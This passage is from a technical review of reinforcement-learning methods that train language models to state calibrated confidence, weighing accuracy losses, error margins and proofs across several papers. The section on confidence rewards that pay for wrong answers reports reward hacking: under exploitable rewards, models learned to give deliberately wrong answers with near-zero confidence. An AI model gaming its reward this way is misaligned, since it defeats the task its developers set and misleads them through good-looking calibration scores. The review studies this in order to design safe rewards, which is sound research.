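This gives a 95% margin of about 3 points, close to the ±3.05 that Damani and colleagues report from resampling the questions. The margin for the difference between two models is larger. If the two scores were independent, the 0.9-point deficit would have a margin of about 4.2 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 3.3.

Because the models answered the same questions, the real margin of error is smaller. If exactly one of them was right on 20% of questions, the margin would be about 2.8 points and the interval would run from −3.7 to +1.9. The result is therefore consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of 3 points. Detecting a true 1-point loss with independent scores would take about 18,000 questions. Damani and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models and found deficits of 0.4 and 0.9 points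 on HotpotQA.

The mathematics result is slightly more precise. The difference across the three datasets is −0.2 points, and combining their published margins gives an overall margin of about 2.5 points.

Training with the confidence reward went along with both losses and gains in accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, some of them too large for the choice of questions to explain. The 3.2-point loss on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The 6.2-point gain on GSM8K after HotpotQA training has a margin of about 2.7 points. These margins don't include the variation between training runs, which might be just as large.

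In the conference abstract, Damani and colleagues claim "no loss in accuracy", which is stronger than these numbers support. MIT EECS's announcement, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, also describes the method as working "without giving up any accuracy". In the caption to their main results, Damani and colleagues call RLCR's accuracy "competitive", which is easier to defend.

### The fall to 43.8%

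One variant, which added a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning, lost far more accuracy. Damani and colleagues added the warm-up because, on mathematics, the RLCR model's analyses were often generic and contained little about particular steps in the solution. The base model solved 500 problems, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, wrote an analysis of each solution. The base model then learned to imitate these analyses before reinforcement learning began.

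The warmed-up model scored 72.2% on mathematics, about the same as the others, but only 43.8% on the five other datasets. That is 7.1 points below RLCR without the warm-up and 4 points below the untrained base model. The researchers first suspected catastrophic forgetting, where new training erases earlier abilities.

When they read the responses, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. They added a prompt instruction not to give arbitrary numbers as final answers to non-mathematical questions, and accuracy rose to 49.8%. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from a formatting habit the model picked up in mathematics training, though they think some forgetting may remain.

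This episode is weak evidence about the confidence reward itself, because Damani and colleagues report no accuracy-only model with the same warm-up. The fault could have come from the warm-up, the mathematics training or both together. The episode does show that a model's measured accuracy can fall sharply even when it still works out many of the right answers.

### Calibration and the written analysis

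On the tasks the models trained on, RLCR improved calibration much more than it changed accuracy. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.37 after accuracy-only training and 0.03 after RLCR. On mathematics, it was 0.26 and 0.10. The reduction of "up to 90 percent" in the announcement matches only the HotpotQA result. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR roughly halved ECE, from 0.46 to 0.21 after HotpotQA training and from 0.49 to 0.25 after mathematics training, but the remaining errors were still large.

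The accuracy-only model's stated confidence is a weak baseline. The researchers obtained it by adding a request for a number to the end of the model's response, and the model nearly always gave one between 90% and 100%. Both models got about 91% of CommonsenseQA questions right, so these high numbers made the accuracy-only model better calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.09 against 0.30 for RLCR, whose confidence was too low. But RLCR's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.50 for the accuracy-only model, so only RLCR's confidence helped to identify wrong answers.

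It is less clear how much of RLCR's improvement depends on the written analysis. Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. One group received the accuracy-only model's responses, which contain no analysis, and the other received RLCR responses with the analysis but not the confidence figure. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters the two groups did about equally well, so a large enough classifier could apparently get the same information from the solution alone.

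RLCR can also work without the model reasoning about its uncertainty, at least on a simple task. In one experiment, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. Trained this way, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

In another ablation, the researchers tested whether the confidence reward needs to act on the answer. They trained the finished accuracy-only model further with the Brier score, applying the training signal only to the analysis and the confidence figure. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, almost the same as RLCR's. ECE was 0.08, so the extra training corrected most of the overconfidence. But AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR, which suggests the model had not learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

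### RLCR as a selective predictor

Damani and colleagues also put RLCR to a harder test by comparing it with the accuracy-only model using several better confidence estimates. One was answer probability, which is the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. Another came from a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained on graded responses. A third came from a probe, a linear predictor that takes the first model's internal activations as input.

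| Model and source of confidence | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy-only, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy-only, probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy-only, classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
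| RLCR after warm-up, stated confidence | – | – | 0.78 | 0.08 |

On HotpotQA, answer probability ranks answers best but has one of the worst calibration errors in the table. Its ranking lead over RLCR is within the margin of error (about 0.04 for each figure), but there is no sign that RLCR ranks answers better. AUGRC, calculated from accuracy and AUROC, is 0.134 for the accuracy-only model with answer probability and 0.145 for RLCR (lower is better). An order-preserving recalibration fitted to some graded answers could correct the poor calibration without further training of the model.

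On mathematics, the classifier's lead is clearer. Averaged over the three datasets, AUGRC is 0.084 for the accuracy-only model with the classifier and 0.102 for RLCR. The two systems have the same ECE and nearly the same accuracy, so nearly all of the difference comes from ranking. The warmed-up RLCR model comes close to the classifier, at 0.087, without a second large model. However, it did badly on other tasks.

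The case for RLCR is stronger on questions unlike its training data. After HotpotQA training, its average AUROC on the six other datasets was 0.68, while none of the external estimators exceeded 0.60. On TriviaQA, it was 1.4 points less accurate than the accuracy-only model, but its AUROC was 0.73, against 0.57 for the best external estimator. These figures give an AUGRC of 0.141 against 0.173 (lower is better), so RLCR's better ranking outweighed its lower accuracy. After mathematics training, its advantage was smaller, with an average AUROC of 0.60 against 0.57.

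Some of RLCR's AUROC may come only from recognizing hard questions. The researchers sampled 16 complete attempts at each question and, separately, 16 analyses of a single attempt. Confidence varied more across attempts than across analyses of the same attempt, so it depended partly on the solution the model had just written. This comparison doesn't show whether better attempts received higher confidence.

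### Using confidence to choose between answers

Stated confidence can also raise accuracy when a model attempts a question several times and the attempts vote on the answer, with each vote weighted by its stated confidence. If three attempts give one answer at 30% confidence and two give another at 60%, the first answer wins an ordinary majority vote by three to two, but the second wins the weighted vote by 1.2 to 0.9.

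Damani and colleagues tried this with the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model on seven datasets. The weighted vote was more accurate on average than both the ordinary vote and taking the most confident attempt, and accuracy rose with the number of attempts under all three methods. They plot the gain but don't state its size. All the attempts came from the RLCR model, so the experiment shows that its confidence figures are useful in voting, but not that it would beat a model trained only for accuracy that took an ordinary vote over the same number of attempts.

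## Confidence rewards that pay for wrong answers

The proof behind RLCR holds only if the reward for a correct answer is large enough relative to the penalty for miscalibration. Otherwise, a model can get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. In July 2026, they worked out which rewards allow it, then trained models on some that do and some that don't. They note that Damani and colleagues had also tried exploitable rewards but had not shown that models exploit them on practical datasets.

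### When giving up pays

RLCR subtracts the Brier penalty once. Suppose a developer who cares more about calibration doubles it:

R = c − 2(q − c)²

As before, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly states p, the correctness term is worth p on average and the doubled penalty costs 2p(1 − p). The expected reward is

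p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below 0.5. An honest attempt with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.125 on average, while "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. The model does best by attempting only questions it is more likely than not to get right.

Adding the logarithmic score to the correctness reward makes matters worse. A right answer then earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q), so the expected reward for an honest attempt is

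p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It crosses zero at p ≈ 0.648. Even an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.07, less than giving up.

The model can learn this strategy gradually during training. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question, of which seven are real attempts that are unlikely to be correct and the eighth is "Unknown" with zero confidence. The eighth will usually score above the group's average, so GRPO will make it more likely.

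### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues describe a confidence reward by two functions. A right answer with confidence q earns f(q), and a wrong one earns g(q). They prove that the reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q at every confidence between 0 and 1.
2. This shared ratio is never positive.
3. At confidence just above zero, f is at least as large as g.

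The first condition follows from requiring that the expected reward, p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q), peak when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p of being right, so its slope there must be zero. The second ensures that as confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.

The third condition rules out the exploit. When the first condition holds, an honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This difference never decreases as p rises, so if it is nonnegative near p = 0, it is nonnegative everywhere, and becoming more likely to be right never lowers the expected reward.

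For a Brier penalty with weight k, f is 1 − k and g is 0 at zero confidence, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. RLCR uses 1, the largest safe weight. No positive weight makes the logarithmic score safe at every confidence, because ln q falls without limit as q approaches zero. A model that states whole percentages can't get arbitrarily close to zero, though. The lowest confidence in the experiments was 1/202, and a log term with a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, is safe at that confidence and above.

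The conditions also connect confidence rewards to the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, whose penalty for errors depends on a confidence threshold t. Every safe reward is a weighted sum of these scores over different values of t, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. RLCR gives most weight to low thresholds, where the penalty for an error is small. Another safe reward, the Brier-log hybrid, weights all thresholds equally, including those near 1, where the penalty is extremely large. It gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

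### What the models learned

For their main experiments, Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model for 500 steps with each reward. The training signal covered the whole response, so it could change the model's answers as well as its confidence. They used Big-Math, DeepMath, HotpotQA and a modified HotpotQA adapted from Damani and colleagues' version. In the modified version, easy questions came with both relevant passages, medium ones with one and hard ones with neither.

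The table gives accuracy in percent on easy, medium and hard questions, in that order.

| Reward | Safe? | Big-Math | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | Yes | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 |
| Log score alone | No | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Brier score alone | No | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Correctness plus full log term | No | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 |
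| Correctness plus doubled Brier term | No | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 |
| Correctness plus log term at 0.19 | In practice | 95 / 74 / 31 | 53 / 41 / 43 | 63 / 42 / 21 |
| RLCR | Yes | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 |
| Brier-log hybrid | Yes | 95 / 75 / 32 | 33 / 23 / 29 | 61 / 40 / 19 |

Models rewarded only with a log or Brier score learned to give wrong answers and report almost no confidence in them. On Big-Math, their accuracy was about 0.01%, but their ECE was 0.005, far lower than that of any useful model in these experiments.

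On modified HotpotQA, training with the doubled Brier term produced 16% fewer right answers than accuracy-only training on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. The loss grew with difficulty because the model earns more reward by giving up when its chance of being right is less than even. That is usually the case when both relevant passages are missing, but many easy questions are above this break-even point, so the model still gains by attempting them. In percentage points, accuracy fell most on medium questions (19 points), because accuracy-only training reached only 21% on hard ones.

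Some of this loss may come from abstention rather than lost ability. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, which the evaluation counted as wrong. The doubled Brier reward effectively gives a reward of 0 for "I don't know", so answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% confident.

The collapse on DeepMath is harder to explain as sensible abstention. A model following the incentive perfectly would still answer the questions it could reliably solve, and the model trained only for accuracy got about half of the easy questions right. But accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty level, possibly because once the model gives up in nearly every sampled response, there are too few real attempts for training to reinforce the good ones.

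### Why Big-Math escaped

The same doubled Brier term lowered accuracy on Big-Math by at most half a point at any difficulty level, while the full log term lowered it by 1.5 to 5.6 points. On the original HotpotQA, where the model had all the passages, accuracy with both rewards was within 1 point of the 66% reached by accuracy-only training.

The break-even rule doesn't necessarily predict a large loss on Big-Math's hard questions, even though average accuracy there was only 32%, because the chance of success can vary widely between attempts. If the model reliably solves a third of the questions and always fails the rest, giving up on the failures loses no right answers. The model also states its confidence after working through the problem, when it may be able to predict fairly well whether its answer is right. Its AUROC of 0.84 on Big-Math with the doubled Brier term is consistent with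 this. Questions with missing passages probably produce more guesses with middling odds, the kind an exploitable reward discourages. Tan and colleagues leave the question of exactly when models exploit these rewards to future work.

Doubling the penalty may even have helped slightly on Big-Math. AUGRC, which combines accuracy and ranking, was 0.089 with the doubled penalty and 0.095 with RLCR (lower is better). The harm an exploitable reward might do therefore depends on the questions, and a developer who tested it only on Big-Math could easily have missed the problem.

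### Safe in theory

The experiments included seven confidence rewards that meet all three conditions. On Big-Math and modified HotpotQA, six of the seven stayed within 1.2 points of accuracy-only training at every difficulty level. On the original HotpotQA, all seven scored lower than accuracy-only training, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. That looks like a small but consistent loss of accuracy. However, all seven were compared with the same accuracy-only run, so the same pattern would appear if that run scored high by chance.

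The Brier-log hybrid is the clear exception. It meets the strict form of the conditions, but it scored 33% on easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53% for accuracy-only training. It was also 17 points lower on medium questions and 13 points lower on hard ones. As with RLCR, a proof about the best strategy does not guarantee that the model will learn it.

The appendices to Tan and colleagues' paper show that at low confidence the hybrid gives about half as much reward as RLCR for an honest attempt. It also gives little incentive to be right, as shown by the difference between its rewards for right and wrong answers at 5% confidence. The table includes Underconfidence-4, a safe reward between RLCR and the hybrid.

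| Reward | Gain from being right at 5% confidence | Accuracy on easy DeepMath |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 1.00 | 53.1% |
| Correctness plus log term at 0.19 | 0.45 | 53.3% |
| RLCR | 0.10 | 51.1% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.07 | 49.5% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier term | −0.80 | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus full log term | −1.94 | 0.0% |

The hybrid also penalizes overconfidence heavily. The penalty for a wrong answer at 95% confidence is 2.05, compared with 0.90 under RLCR. Early in training, an overconfident model therefore increases its reward most by lowering its confidence, and once its confidence is low, correct answers add little reward. On a difficult dataset, its confidence could stay low for a long time. This would also explain why the hybrid did no harm on Big-Math, where the model soon gets many questions right and can increase its reward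 by raising its confidence again.

This explanation fits the numbers, but no experiment isolates it. Badly formatted responses may also have contributed. Tan and colleagues attribute an odd calibration result for another model, Qwen3-4B, on DeepMath to such formatting, but they report low rates of it in most of the 3-billion-parameter runs.

If the explanation is right, a reward should avoid a negative incentive and also keep a substantial bonus for correctness at low confidence. The log term at 0.19 does this, and training with it matched or slightly exceeded accuracy-only training at all three DeepMath levels.

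### Earlier methods that reward only calibration

Two earlier papers used rewards with no bonus for correctness. Rewards of this type drove accuracy to zero in these experiments, but neither paper reported a collapse in accuracy.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, trained Mistral-7B with the reward

R = 1 − 2(c − q)²

This reward resembles the doubled Brier reward, but it gives the 1 for every answer, right or wrong, so a right answer with full confidence and a wrong answer with zero confidence both get the maximum reward. Nothing in the method as described prevents the reward from changing the answers.

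Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate examples built from its own responses to 90,000 HotpotQA questions. For each question, they sampled 100 responses, grouped similar ones and kept a correct response as the example. The size of that response's group determined the example's confidence score, so a correct response from a group of 70 received a 7 out of 10. GPT-4 compared the different responses and explained in writing what the model seemed uncertain about.

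Average accuracy over six datasets was 56.6% before reinforcement learning and 58.4% after it. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.3 points on three datasets and rose by 1.2 to 6.9 on the other three. Xu and colleagues conclude that estimating confidence does not conflict with the original task. However, they didn't run reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy alone, so the results can't show whether that would have raised accuracy more.

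Another of their runs used a simpler reward that gives q for a right answer and −q for a wrong one. This is not a proper scoring rule, but it never gives a wrong answer more than a right one. Accuracy averaged 59.5% and was higher than with the main reward on five of the six datasets.

The main reward did no obvious damage, possibly because training was short. It took about an hour on four graphics cards, while Tan and colleagues' Qwen2.5 runs took between 20 hours and 3 days on part of a faster card. The imitation stage also used only correct answers, so the model may rarely have produced the deliberately wrong answers that the reward would have reinforced.

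The calibration results are weaker than they look. Xu and colleagues calculate ECE without bins, as the average absolute difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome. On HotpotQA, their model had an ECE of 0.356 and an accuracy of 35.9%. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer zero confidence would have had an ECE of about 0.359.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) avoids the exploit by training only the model's stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The model writes an answer first, and training then treats that answer as a fixed part of the input. The reward is the logarithmic score, ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Because the answer is fixed, the model can raise its reward only by stating a better confidence.

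*Rewarding Doubt* also clips the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 before taking the logarithm. The worst score is then about −6.9 instead of minus infinity, which keeps one confident error from overwhelming the rest of a training batch. Holding the answers fixed removes the incentive to be wrong, which clipping alone would not do. Tan and colleagues also kept confidence away from 0 and 1 in their log-only runs, and accuracy still fell to zero.

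The researchers trained five models on TriviaQA and tested them on other questions from the same dataset:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.1% | 63.1% | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 65.0% | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.9% | 41.9% | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
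| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 52.8% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.9% | 68.3% | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe accuracy as stable, which is fair on average, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.6 points and Gemma-2-9B gained 1.4. Both changes are slightly larger than the margin of error for a difference, about 1.2 points. Holding the answers fixed during training removes the reward for changing them, but the same weights produce both answers and confidence, so training the confidence can still change the answers.

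For Llama-3-8B, the trained confidence ranked answers better than two external estimators did. Its AUROC was 0.86, against 0.82 for both a classifier that used the model's internal activations and a method that compared ten sampled answers. On medical exam questions, which the model had not trained on, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE did not improve.

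Damani and colleagues applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence, and found that holding the answers fixed does not always produce a useful ranking. This design also prevents the reward from improving the answers, so these results show that a model can learn to state its confidence without losing much accuracy, but not that it can learn both skills together without a tradeoff.

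## Accuracy losses on contest mathematics and code

The main evidence that training for accuracy and calibration together makes a model less accurate comes from Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026). On a mathematics contest, a model trained for both with RLCR scored 32.8%, while one trained only for accuracy scored 40.0%. On a set of programming problems, the scores were 26.7% and 32.0%. These results contradict the "no loss in accuracy" that Damani and colleagues reported. Ma and colleagues offer a proof that the two goals conflict, and a method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), that trains answers and confidence separately.

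They trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, using the model's non-thinking mode, which switches off the long reasoning it can write before answering. Each run lasted about 120 steps, with eight responses per question and at most 3,000 tokens per response. They tested the models on MATH-500, the 2023 and 2024 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest for students who do well in the AMC. For code, they trained separate models and tested them on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and on HumanEval+, a set of shorter programming tasks.

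### The cost of asking for confidence

Ma and colleagues tested the accuracy-only model twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that also asked for a confidence figure after the answer.

| Test | Accuracy-only, plain prompt | Accuracy-only, asked for confidence | RLCR | RLCR minus accuracy-only, both asked for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% | +2.2 |
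| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% | −7.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% | −4.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% | +3.0 |
| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% | +1.6 |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% | −0.9 |

RLCR scores 3.9 points lower than the accuracy-only model when that model gets the plain prompt. But just asking the accuracy-only model for its confidence lowers its score by 3.0 points, about three quarters of that gap. The same request lowers the untrained model's score by 2.6 points. When both trained models are asked for their confidence, RLCR is more accurate on three of the five tests and less accurate on the two AIME exams.

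Neither baseline quite isolates the effect of the reward. The accuracy-only model was trained without the confidence request, while the RLCR model trained with it for 120 steps. The 57.4% may therefore reflect an unfamiliar prompt, which would make RLCR look better than it should. A developer could also avoid the loss of accuracy by letting the accuracy-only model finish its answer before asking for its confidence, as Damani and colleagues did. The missing control is a model trained with the confidence request but rewarded only for correct answers.

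DCPO comes close to that control, because it rewards answers only for correctness and its prompt includes a request for confidence throughout training. It averaged 60.8%, so a model can apparently learn to state its confidence without losing the 3 points. By this comparison, RLCR is 4.3 points less accurate than DCPO, and the response format explains little of the gap.

### Two problems out of thirty

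AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 7.2 points is about two problems. Ma and colleagues ran their smaller tests four times and averaged the results, so each AIME score should be based on 120 answers. A score of 40.0% matches 48 right answers, but no whole number of right answers gives RLCR's 32.8%, since 39 would give 32.5% and 40 would give 33.3%. The 32.8% may come from a different number of samples or be a misprint.

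If the 120 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error for the 7.2-point difference would be about 12 points. The margin for these particular problems is probably smaller, because a model solves some of them nearly every time and others almost never. But more attempts at the same 30 problems don't test how well the result holds on other problems. If answers are again treated as independent, the margin for the five-test average is about 4 points, at least as large as the gap to either baseline. Ma and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

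The average also gives each test equal weight, so the 60 AIME problems count for 40% and the 500 MATH-500 problems for 20%. If every problem counted equally, RLCR would be about 1.5 points ahead of the accuracy-only model with the confidence request, and about 1.1 points behind it with the plain prompt.

An accuracy loss on only the hardest exams would be consistent with the weaker incentive that RLCR gives on hard questions. It could also come from shorter responses. Ma and colleagues report that responses averaged 1,300 tokens after accuracy-only training and 1,292 after DCPO, but they give no figure for RLCR. AIME problems tend to need the longest solutions, so a model that learned to stop early, or reached a length limit, would lose the most accuracy on them.

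RLCR scored lower than accuracy-only training on all three code benchmarks: by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 3.0 on v6 and 1.3 on HumanEval+. However, the accuracy-only model has just one set of code scores, probably from the plain prompt. Those scores match the ones for a separate confidence classifier applied to the model's answers, and in the mathematics results that classifier used plain-prompt answers. If so, part of the loss on code may again come from asking the model to state its confidence. LiveCodeBench v5 is also a fairly small test. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 279 problems. With one answer to each, the margin of error on a 5.3-point difference would be about 7.5 points.

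The clearest single loss is on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 36.3% on MATH-500 after accuracy-only training and 28.8% after RLCR in tests by Ma and colleagues. That gap is larger than its margin of error of about 6 points. Qwen3-14B scored lower with RLCR than with accuracy-only training on all five mathematics tests, by 4.5 points on average. Ma and colleagues don't say which prompt they gave the accuracy-only models in these runs.

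### The gradient-conflict proposition

Ma and colleagues argue that such losses are to be expected. For a given question, let R(y) be 1 if the complete response y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ(y) be the confidence attached to it, between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy A is the average of R over the responses it might write, and its confidence C is the average of φ over the same responses. A calibration loss ℓ(C, A) compares the two averages and grows with C whenever C is above A.

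The proposition applies when the model is overconfident (C is greater than A) and tends to give right responses higher confidence than wrong ones, so that the covariance of R and φ is positive. Under these assumptions, the direction of training that raises accuracy and the direction that lowers the calibration loss have a negative inner product, so a small step in either direction undoes some progress in the other.

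For the proof, let g(y) be the gradient of the log-probability of response y, and let F be the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in the model's weights alters the probabilities of its responses. Then

∇A = E[(R − A) g]

∇C = E[(φ − C) g]

∇Aᵀ F⁻¹ ∇C = Cov(R, φ)

Lowering the calibration loss means moving along −(∂ℓ/∂C) ∇C. The inner product of the two directions is therefore −(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ), which is negative under the assumptions. In plain terms, an overconfident model lowers its average confidence by making high-confidence responses rarer, and those are the responses most likely to be right. (The third line is exact for a model that can adjust the probability of every response separately, which a real network can't do.)

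This does not contradict the theorem behind RLCR. The theorem is about the response with the highest expected reward, while the proposition is about one small step from an overconfident starting point, and two goals with the same optimum can require different steps to reach it. Accuracy need not fall when the inner product is negative, because the push towards accuracy may be stronger than the push towards calibration.

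The proof has a gap, though. The calibration loss depends on both accuracy and confidence, but the derivation holds accuracy fixed when it differentiates the loss. The appendix justifies this step with an "Assumption 3" that the proposition doesn't list. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and attaches 95% confidence to right answers and 85% to wrong ones. Its average confidence is 89%, which is 49 points too high. If its accuracy improves to 50%, its average confidence rises to 90%, but the excess shrinks to 40 points. The derivation includes the 1-point rise in confidence but omits the 10-point rise in accuracy. If the loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, including the change in accuracy removes the conflict, because average confidence can't rise faster than accuracy while the confidence attached to right and wrong answers stays the same.

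The proposition also models confidence differently from the methods it is meant to explain. A model that writes out its confidence can lower that number without changing its answer, so it can become less confident without making any answer rarer. RLCR also compares each stated confidence with the outcome of that response, rather than comparing averages. In the example, a right answer at 95% has a Brier penalty of 0.0025, and a wrong answer at 85% has a penalty of 0.72. Making right answers more common therefore lowers the average penalty, so RLCR's calibration term also favours accuracy for this overconfident model.

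### Confidence taken from token probabilities

Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C²GSPG*, prove nearly the opposite of Ma and colleagues' result for a method included in Ma and colleagues' comparison (as CCGSPG). The method measures the model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in its response, rather than having the model state a number. An extra training term pushes that confidence towards 1 for right responses and towards 0 for wrong ones. With right-or-wrong rewards, the accuracy and calibration terms always have the same sign, so both make a right response more likely and a wrong one less likely. The result differs from Ma and colleagues' because the loss here scores each response against its own outcome.

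Accuracy can still fall if the calibration term is weighted too heavily. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 and then 0.5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, average accuracy fell from 44.6% to 44.3% and then 43.4%, compared with 42.8% for GRPO. They suggest that a large weight acts like too large a learning rate. Calibration improved only slightly, with an ECE of 0.46 at the highest weight compared with 0.50 for GRPO.

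In Ma and colleagues' tests, this method averaged 57.6%, 2.8 points below the 60.4% from the plain prompt. The plain prompt is the fair comparison because this method doesn't ask the model for its confidence, so the response format can't explain the gap. But the method also changes how GRPO weights responses, so the calibration term may not be the cause. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, used another joint method that trained a model to assign higher probability to right responses than to wrong ones, and found accuracy equal to or better than GRPO's.

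### Separate credit for answers and confidence

A single reward for the whole response can reward or penalize the wrong part of it, even when accuracy and calibration don't conflict. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right, seven with 95% confidence and one with 50%. Accuracy-only training would leave the model unchanged, because every response gets the same reward. Under RLCR, the response with 50% confidence gets a lower reward than the others, so GRPO makes all of it less likely, including the correct working.

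DCPO prevents this in four steps:

1. The model writes its working and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
2. The answer part earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence part loses the absolute difference between the stated figure and a target.
3. GRPO's comparison within the group runs separately on the two rewards, which gives each response two scores.
4. A mask applies the answer score only to the tokens of the working and answer, and the confidence score only to the confidence tokens.

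The target is halfway between the outcome of that response and the share of the group that was right. If six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for each right response and 0.375 for each wrong one. Ma and colleagues include the group's accuracy because it is a steadier signal, with one eighth of the variance of a single outcome. Fan and colleagues, who use the same target, calculate that it has about a third of the variance of a single outcome. But they also show that with this target, the stated confidence that minimizes the expected squared error moves only 56% of the way from the question's average success rate to the particular attempt's chance of being right.

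DCPO uses absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule, although Ma and colleagues' theorem for the method assumes one. If a model solves a question 70% of the time and can't tell which of its attempts are correct, the targets are about 0.85 for correct attempts and 0.35 for incorrect ones. Stating 85% then gives an average error of 0.15, while stating the true 70% gives 0.21, so the model earns more reward by overstating its confidence by 15 points.

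In practice, DCPO's ECE was 0.128, slightly lower than RLCR's 0.139 and far below the 0.372 of the accuracy-only model's stated confidence. Its main advantage over RLCR was accuracy. Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the method:

| Version | Average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target uses group accuracy only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Target uses the response's own outcome only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
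| No separation of answer and confidence | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Without the separation, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence that the two goals interfere with each other. But calibration also got much worse, so this version did not trade accuracy for calibration. Its ECE was nearly twice that of RLCR, which also uses a single reward for the whole response.

The 2.1-point drop in accuracy in the third row is harder to explain, because only the reward on the confidence tokens changed and the answer tokens still trained on correctness as before. The same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, so the mask may not completely isolate the answers. The drop could also be chance, since two training runs can differ by 2 points that way, and in that case much of the 3.5-point effect could be chance too.

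### Two repeats of the comparison

Two other groups trained Qwen3-8B with both RLCR and DCPO while testing methods of their own. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) followed Ma and colleagues' setup closely but sampled ten answers to each AIME and AMC problem. Fan and colleagues allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens and trained each model three times. Their accuracy-only model appears to have been asked for an analysis and a confidence figure during training, as their other models were, which would make it the control missing from the original study.

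| Study and test | Accuracy-only, plain prompt | Accuracy-only, asked for confidence | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% |
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics tests | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ni and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 47.3% | 43.0% | 32.3% | 39.3% |
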